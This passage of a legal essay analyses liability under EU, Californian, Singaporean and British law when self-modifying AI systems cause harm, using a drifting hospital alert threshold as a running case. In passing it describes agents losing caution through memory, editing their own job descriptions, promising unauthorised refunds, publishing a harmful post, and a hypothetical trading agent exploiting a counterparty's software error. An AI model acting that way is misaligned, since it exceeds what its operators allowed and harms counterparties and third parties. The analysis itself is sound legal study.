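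The AI Act relies heavily on governance rules that banks already follow. Suppose a bank develops and uses a model that assesses customers' creditworthiness and recalibrates itself every month. The bank is both provider and deployer. According to Osborne Clarke's text, following the internal governance rules in EU financial law satisfies the bank's duty as a deployer to monitor the model. It also satisfies most of the bank's duty as a provider to have a quality management system, including the accountability framework. As a provider, the bank must still arrange risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting under the AI Act. The bank's financial supervisor will normally enforce the Act's requirements too.

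This spares the bank from running two sets of procedures. It also makes the treatment of a monthly recalibration depend a good deal on how well financial governance rules handle models that change themselves.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), another financial law, has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers technology risks, incident reporting, testing and outside suppliers. Nannini and colleagues explain that a company whose agent handles credit checks or insurance claims may count as such a supplier. If it does, the bank has to pass some of its own obligations on to the company through their contract. The European financial supervisors can oversee the most critical suppliers directly, and published the first list of these suppliers in November 2025.

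### Which rules bind now

| Instrument | Legally binding? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 20, 25 and 26 | Yes | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Yes | From 2 August 2026 on paper |
| EU data protection law | Yes | Already |
| DORA | Yes | Since 17 January 2025, for finance |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Yes | Since 11 September 2026 |
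| Blue Guide | No | Already in use as guidance |
| Singapore's framework for agents | No | Published in 2026 as guidance |

The second row is odd because the July amendments postponed the sections of the Act that contain Articles 20, 25 and 26 but didn't postpone Articles 72 and 73. Those two articles concern only high-risk systems, and the amendments also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A provider therefore probably has nothing to monitor or report under Articles 72 and 73 before December 2027.

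The Cyber Resilience Act already requires makers of software with a network connection to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours and severe incidents within 72 hours. This could apply to an agent that customers install on their computers, though perhaps not to one they use only through a website. It wouldn't apply to an agent that became less careful through its own experience, unless that also created a security problem.

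Singapore's framework gives more practical advice than the AI Act on which of an agent's changes people should review and approve. Companies can adopt that advice now, but regulators can't enforce it. Until the EU's high-risk rules apply, a retailer that wants the provider of its hiring software to monitor and report drift should put both duties in the contract.

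## Liability when a self-made change causes harm

A contract may oblige a provider to report drift to the hospital or retailer that bought its system, but an injured patient who never signed it needs a separate legal claim. Under *product liability*, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it took every care, so the claim depends mainly on how safe the system was. Under *negligence*, people and organisations must pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the claim depends mainly on what they could have foreseen and done about it.

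### Software that keeps learning

Europe's product liability law dates from 1985. Its replacement, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, which left products from that day under neither the old rules nor the new until the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. The old rules still govern earlier products, so an injured patient first has to find out when the provider put the ward alert system on the market.

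The European Union's new *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product. Its explanatory recitals extend this to software used over the internet and treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for any defect.

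Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Unpredictability, which Matthias thought might leave nobody to blame, therefore does not excuse the manufacturer.

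The court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. The ward system is a similar product, although it was approved to miss up to 20 patients in every 100, which is more than most people would accept in a smoke alarm. The provider can't solve this with a warning in the manual, because Recital 31 doesn't let a provider avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

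### A defect that appears after the sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. This defence would be very useful to the provider of a self-changing system. The ward system's provider, for example, could argue that the system arrived with a threshold of 0.30 and that any defect arose later.

Article 11 removes the defence when the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, if that cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it authorises a modification or is merely able to supply updates. Recital 50 mentions machine-learning algorithms as one source of later defects for which manufacturers remain liable. A provider that can still send the hospital an update therefore can't use the system's behaviour on the day of sale as a defence.

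The defence might still succeed if the provider could not update the system, for example because the hospital ran it on an isolated network. Even then, the patient could argue that the defect was in the routine that moves the threshold, which was part of the product from the start. That argument seems right if the routine had a design flaw, but it is less convincing if the routine was sound and learned from the hospital's faulty records.

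The definition of control could give some providers a reason to stop offering updates. The Directive doesn't require updates, though other EU laws do for many products. A provider that stopped updates to avoid liability would also lose its way to correct a bad self-made change.

It is unclear who counts as the manufacturer when a hospital retrains the model against the instructions. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. The provider didn't authorise the retraining, which suggests that the hospital should replace it as manufacturer. But the provider can still send updates, so on a literal reading of the definition of "manufacturer's control", the product never left that control. The hospital might also argue that it only kept using a system already in service.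 A court could avoid an unfair result by asking who controlled the particular modification, but the definition doesn't clearly require that.

Manufacturers have another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect while they controlled the product. Discoverability is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company's own ignorance doesn't help it. A provider that still controls a coding agent with a memory could therefore hardly claim that the loss of caution Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 was impossible to discover.

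### When learning makes a new product

The Directive uses the test for substantial modification from product safety law where that law has one. For high-risk AI, this is the AI Act's test, including the exception for planned learning in Recital 128 of the Act. Under Recital 40 of the Directive, if continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, the modified system counts as reaching the market when the change happens.

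That moment matters because the right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product reaches the market. Suppose the provider sold the ward system in January 2027. A patient injured in 2036 would have to sue by January 2037. If the weekly routine had pushed the catch rate below 80% in March 2030, and this counted as a substantial modification, a new period would run until March 2040. A model that declined a little every week would have no obvious date on which it became a new product, and the lawyers would have to look for one in the change log. (For injuries that are slow to emerge, the limit is 25 years.)

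The same rule makes it unclear whether the new Directive can apply to older systems. Suppose a hospital bought its system in 2025, and by 2028 the system's learning had taken it outside its approved range. Recital 39 treats a substantially modified product as new, so the patient could argue that the new Directive applies. The provider could reply that "placing on the market" means the first supply of a product, which happened in 2025. The patient has the better argument if a court follows the rule's purpose, but the definitions give the provider some support.

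Planned and unplanned changes can each improve a system or make it unsafe, so whether a change is a substantial modification doesn't determine whether the product is defective.

### Getting the records into court

The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The patient on the ward may not even know that the threshold can change.

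Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made the claim plausible. According to Recital 42, this includes documents the defendant has to compile from existing information. The provider might therefore have to turn thousands of log entries into a readable list of the thresholds in force that winter.

The court can also presume part of the case, although the defendant may rebut each presumption.

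| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | Possible example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective | The provider withholds the threshold log |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | The system can't keep logs that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective | The system gives every patient the same estimated risk and never sends an alert |
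| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm | A missed alert leads to late treatment |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of these is too difficult to prove | Nobody can explain why a retrained model lowered the patient's estimate |

The last presumption may be the most useful for systems that change themselves. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of difficulty, and the claimant can show that proof would be hard without explaining how the AI works.

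Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it may not cover a configuration that the provider never saved. Until the AI Act's logging duty applies, a provider that carelessly kept no records could be better off than one whose log shows exactly what went wrong. Without a record, the patient would have to rely on another presumption, most likely the last one, or on a logging duty in some other safety law.

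The hospital may hold the best evidence even when the patient sues only the provider. Germany's new product liability act lets courts order disclosure from third parties, including software suppliers and market surveillance authorities, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If a third party refuses, the court can penalise it but can't presume a defect. An independent expert can also examine secret material such as source code and training data before the other side gets access.

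### Harms and claimants outside the Directive

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. If an agent wrote itself a faulty clean-up tool and deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. If they had a free backup, they might have no financial loss to claim.

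Purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't by themselves give rise to a claim. This excludes many of the harms that self-changing agents seem most likely to cause. If a retrained hiring model rejected an applicant because of her age, she would have to rely on equality law. A shop whose customer-service agent had learned to give unreasonable refunds would have to rely on its contract with the provider. Scott Shambaugh could not have claimed for damage to his reputation alone.

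ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses that its AI agent causes. The Directive wouldn't change that, because it makes sellers of agents liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money. Article 15 prevents a seller from using a contract to exclude liability to the injured person for harms the Directive does cover.

### Late national laws and a missing directive

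A directive generally takes effect through national laws, and EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to bring theirs into force. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found that Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 other countries had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. Germany published its act on 27 October.

Other countries were still far behind in the final week. On 4 December, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria had consulted on a draft but its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported the same day that Ireland had published no draft, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. Patients in such countries may have to rely on the old national rules for a while, even if their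 hospital's system is new.

National laws will also differ. Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the presumption for cases that are difficult to prove. A claim over the same retrained model could therefore be easier to win in Sweden than in Germany.

The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. But the Act doesn't help the rejected job applicant much, because it imposes duties on companies without giving people who suffer harm a general right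 to compensation.

Italy has filled part of this gap with its own decree. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, the decree, in force since 30 September 2026, lets courts order companies to disclose an AI system's logs, technical documents and information about human oversight. It covers contract and other civil claims, so it could help people with purely financial losses. If a company breaches a duty under the AI Act and the harm results from that breach, the court presumes the causal link unless the company rebuts it. This presumption will have limited use for a hiring model until the Act's high-risk duties apply in December 2027. The decree doesn't make anyone liable without fault.

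### Negligence and reasonable monitoring

A claimant who can't use product liability may still be able to show that somebody was careless. The details vary by country, but the claimant usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A breach of a regulatory duty can help prove carelessness.

Courts don't usually require the defendant to have foreseen the exact course of events. The ward system provider's engineers could have foreseen that the routine would raise the threshold during an outbreak, even though the provider couldn't have known that it would be 0.33 on a particular night in January. The provider will want to describe the event narrowly, as this setting on this night, while the patient will describe it broadly. As with moral blame, the useful description suggests a precaution, in this case counting only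 false alarms.

The hospital's position depends more on monitoring. American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which it is negligent to omit a precaution if its burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose the ward's threshold rises to 0.34 and the system's catch rate falls from 85% to 78%. With four deteriorating patients a week, it would miss about 15 more a year. If one in ten of them suffered a lasting injury costing €100,000, the expected loss would be about €150,000 a year. If a daily check of the threshold and the monitor's messages cost €10,000 a year and prevented even a tenth of that loss, about €15,000, the hospital would be negligent not to do it.

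The formula doesn't require every possible check. A court shouldn't blame the hospital for failing to detect a small fall in the catch rate within a month, but it can expect closer checks on the threshold, which software can read in seconds. The formula also leaves out whether it is fair for patients to bear the risk while the hospital saves the money.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

A defendant might admit that an AI system caused the harm but deny responsibility because the system acted on its own. California has barred this defence since 1 January 2026. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

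According to an analysis written for the California Legislature, existing law focuses on human action and allows a defence when harm has an independent cause. The concern is that if an AI system misdiagnosed a patient, its developer or user might argue that the system's independence absolved them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists a labour federation among the bill's supporters, and the technology industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

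The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. The prohibition doesn't create liability, so a patient suing for negligence still has to prove carelessness. The defendant can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability.

That exception matters a good deal for self-made changes. The provider of the ward system can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the system chose 0.33 by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen the change. The two arguments may rest on nearly the same facts, so a lawyer will naturally try to recast the first as the second. But to decide whether the change was foreseeable, the court would look at what people knew and which limits they set, which it would not have reached if autonomy were a defence.

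If someone sued MJ Rathbun's operator in California, the operator could not use the agent's independence as a defence. The claimant would still have to prove that the post was unlawful and that the operator was legally at fault.

### Treating an agent like an employee

In many legal systems, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Applying the same rule to AI agents seems natural. A company that uses an agent to answer customers benefits from its work, decides what it may do, and can spread the cost of mistakes across its sales.

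The analogy is imperfect, however, because an employer is usually liable for a wrong that the employee committed, such as careless driving. The law doesn't impose a duty of care on an AI agent, so strictly speaking the agent has committed no wrong for which the company could be liable. A court could ask whether a human who did the same thing in the same job would have been careless. That test works for an agent that gives a customer dangerous advice, but less well for the ward system, because no human nurse adjusts a numerical threshold every week.

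Self-made changes also make it harder to say what the agent's job is. An employer may escape liability if an employee was pursuing a private errand. The employee can't extend the job by rewriting the job description, but an agent may do so by editing its self-description file. If the current file defined the job, the company would be liable for whatever the agent had added, but if only the original file counted, the company could disown changes it had allowed. It would be fairer to define the job by what the company let the agent do, including which parts of the file it could edit.

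Agency law addresses the related question of when one person can bind another to a contract. A business may be bound if it gave customers good reason to believe that its representative had authority, even when the representative exceeded private instructions. If a shop's agent learns to promise refunds, a customer who reasonably relied on the promise could have a good claim, because the shop can't expect customers to know that the agent's behavior has changed. This rule protects people who deal with the agent, but not a bystander such as Shambaugh, who never relied on its authority.

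### Whose knowledge counts when software makes a deal

Some claims and defences depend on what a party knew, which is hard to determine when software made the decision. The Singapore Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between computer programs. Quoine ran a trading platform, and an error in its software led to trades at extraordinary prices that gave B2C2 a windfall. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

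Quoine relied on *unilateral mistake*, a rule that can undo a contract when one side was mistaken and the other knew it. But nobody on either side had considered these trades before they happened. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the majority looked to the programmer's knowledge, because an algorithm stays within the parameters its programmer set and generally does only what it was programmed to do.

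The programs were *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output. Asia Law Network describes the court as tracing that output back to Mr Boonen, who wrote B2C2's software. The court asked whose knowledge mattered, when that person had it, and what kind of knowledge it was. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the test was whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept such an offer, and whether he acted to exploit this. The defence failed, and B2C2 won.

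The reasoning would work for the ward system's weekly routine, which is deterministic and has limits set by a person. An investigator can therefore trace the threshold of 0.33 back to the engineer who allowed thresholds up to 0.35.

Judging a trade only by what the programmer knew works badly for a program that writes its own rules. Suppose a company's trading agent notices that another firm's software accepts absurd prices after an outage, and saves a note to offer such prices after every outage. Its next such trade would result from that note, which it based on market data the programmer never saw. If only the programmer's knowledge counts, the company can keep the money, even though a human trader who had noticed the same pattern would have known that the other side was mistaken. The company would be better off the less its staff knew about the agent.

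The Court of Appeal reduced this problem by considering the programmer's state of mind up to the time of the contract, whereas the lower court had considered it only when he wrote the software. If a programmer reads the note before the next outage, his knowledge of the plan therefore counts. Avoiding the logs might not protect him, because the test includes what he should have known. A court could go further and treat the agent's stored note as the company's own knowledge, much as it can with what employees know, but the court in *Quoine* didn't have to decide that. *Quoine* was also a contract case, so a court hearing an injury claim could apply its reasoning only by analogy.

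### British proposals and the limits of insurance

Northern Ireland has to implement the new Directive, but it doesn't apply in Great Britain, where product liability still rests on a 1987 act. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, set out the scope of a review in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). According to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, the terms mention opacity, autonomy and latency as reasons why people may struggle to bring claims over AI. A harmful self-made change can involve all three, since it may be hard to see, have no human author, and cause injury months later.

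The Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists a public consultation from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes proposals to cover software and AI, clarify liability after a substantial modification, and restart the ten-year limit after such a modification. In cases of exceptional difficulty, the defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to rebut a presumption of defect. A provider could use good logs to contest the claim, but might prefer to pay half if it had lost them.

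The proposals differ from the Directive in some respects. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) notes that connected digital services would not count as products, because claimants could sue the producer directly. The proposals are provisional, and the government need not adopt them.

Winning a claim is of little use if the defendant can't pay, so the defendant's insurance matters too. Matheson warn that the Directive creates risks that existing policies may not cover, and that treating software as a product could blur the boundary between product liability and cyber insurance. They advise companies to check exclusions, definitions and the events that trigger cover. A self-made change could cause problems with each of these. An insurer that assessed the version with a threshold of 0.30 might object that it had never agreed to cover a model that later retrained itself. A policy that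 excluded unapproved changes would exclude almost every self-made change outside the permitted range, unless approval of the plan counted as approval of whatever changes it led to.

Mondaq explains that under Italy's decree, a prospective claimant can demand details of the other side's liability insurance within 30 days and can sue the insurer directly, up to the policy limits. This would make it easier to find a source of compensation, but it wouldn't make the insurer cover harm that the policy excludes.

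### Three versions of the ward case

Suppose a private company sold the alert system to the hospital in 2027, in an EU country that had put the Directive into national law. The company can still update the software. The system issues no alert when a patient deteriorates, and the patient suffers lasting injury.

| Version | Threshold that night | Patient's highest estimated risk | What the hospital knew |
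|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the permitted range | 0.33, after three weeks of frequent alarms | 0.32 | Nothing unusual |
| Outside the permitted range | 0.36, after a fault in the weekly routine | 0.35 | Nothing unusual |
| Ignored drift alarm | 0.34, with the catch rate down to 78% | 0.32 | The monitor had warned of a decline six weeks earlier |

No court has yet decided a case like this under the Directive, so the outcomes below are predictions.

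**Inside the permitted range.** A claim against the provider based only on the 0.33 threshold would probably fail. The system still caught 82% of deteriorating patients, more than its approval required, and nobody can expect it to catch everyone. The patient's stronger argument is that the routine counted correct alarms as well as false ones, which made the system less sensitive during an outbreak. This design flaw existed from the start, and the provider could have avoided it by having nurses mark false alarms. On these facts, the patient should probably win under the Directive.

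The provider could point to its approval, but this helps only if legal requirements caused the defect. The approval allowed a threshold of 0.33 but did not require it.

The patient also has to show that an alert would have made a difference. At 0.30, the system would have sent one. In the earlier examples, early treatment prevented three-quarters of the expected deteriorations, which would be enough for a court that applies a "more likely than not" standard. In countries that require a higher probability, the patient could ask the court to presume the link because late treatment is a typical result of a missed alert.

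In a negligence claim, the patient would make much the same case against the provider, whose engineers could have foreseen an outbreak. The hospital would probably not be liable, because it used an approved system as instructed and had no warning.

The patient's claim under the Directive is easiest when the setting was outside the permitted range. An estimated risk of 0.35 would have triggered an alert at every permitted setting, so the link to the fault is clear. The provider can't defend itself by arguing that the fault appeared after the sale, because it still controlled the software. The claim doesn't depend on whether one week at 0.36 was long enough to count as a substantial modification.

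The provider was probably negligent too, since a few lines of code could have kept the threshold at or below 0.35. But suppose the provider had written and thoroughly tested that code, and a rare error in another company's component disabled the code. The provider might then win the negligence case because it had taken reasonable care, but still have to pay under the Directive. The component's manufacturer could also be liable. The hospital again had no warning and would probably not be negligent, unless the instructions required it to check the threshold every day.

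If the hospital ignored an alarm for six weeks, the patient has a strong negligence claim against it. The hospital knew that the system might be missing more patients, and a nurse could have paused the routine and restored the setting to 0.30 in a minute. The hospital could argue that the monitor often gave false alarms, but that would justify only a cautious first response, not six weeks of inaction. The patient has to rely on negligence because the hospital didn't make or modify the system and so isn't liable under the Directive.

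The hospital's failure wouldn't release the provider, because Article 13 doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's omission contributes to the harm. The patient still has to show a defect, and the provider will argue that a system whose monitor gives a timely warning is as safe as anyone can expect. That argument is reasonable but probably insufficient, because the catch rate was below the approved minimum and the provider could foresee that busy staff would sometimes miss a message. It could have designed the system to return to 0.30 automatically when the alarm went unanswered.

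In a negligence claim, the working alarm would help the provider more, because it is evidence that the provider considered drift and took a precaution. The provider would lose most of that advantage if it had received the same warning and also done nothing.

The patient could therefore sue both the provider and the hospital, but could not recover the same loss twice. If the provider paid, national law might let it recover part of the money from the hospital. The two would then argue about who received the monitor's message, when they read it, and whether they had authority to change the threshold.
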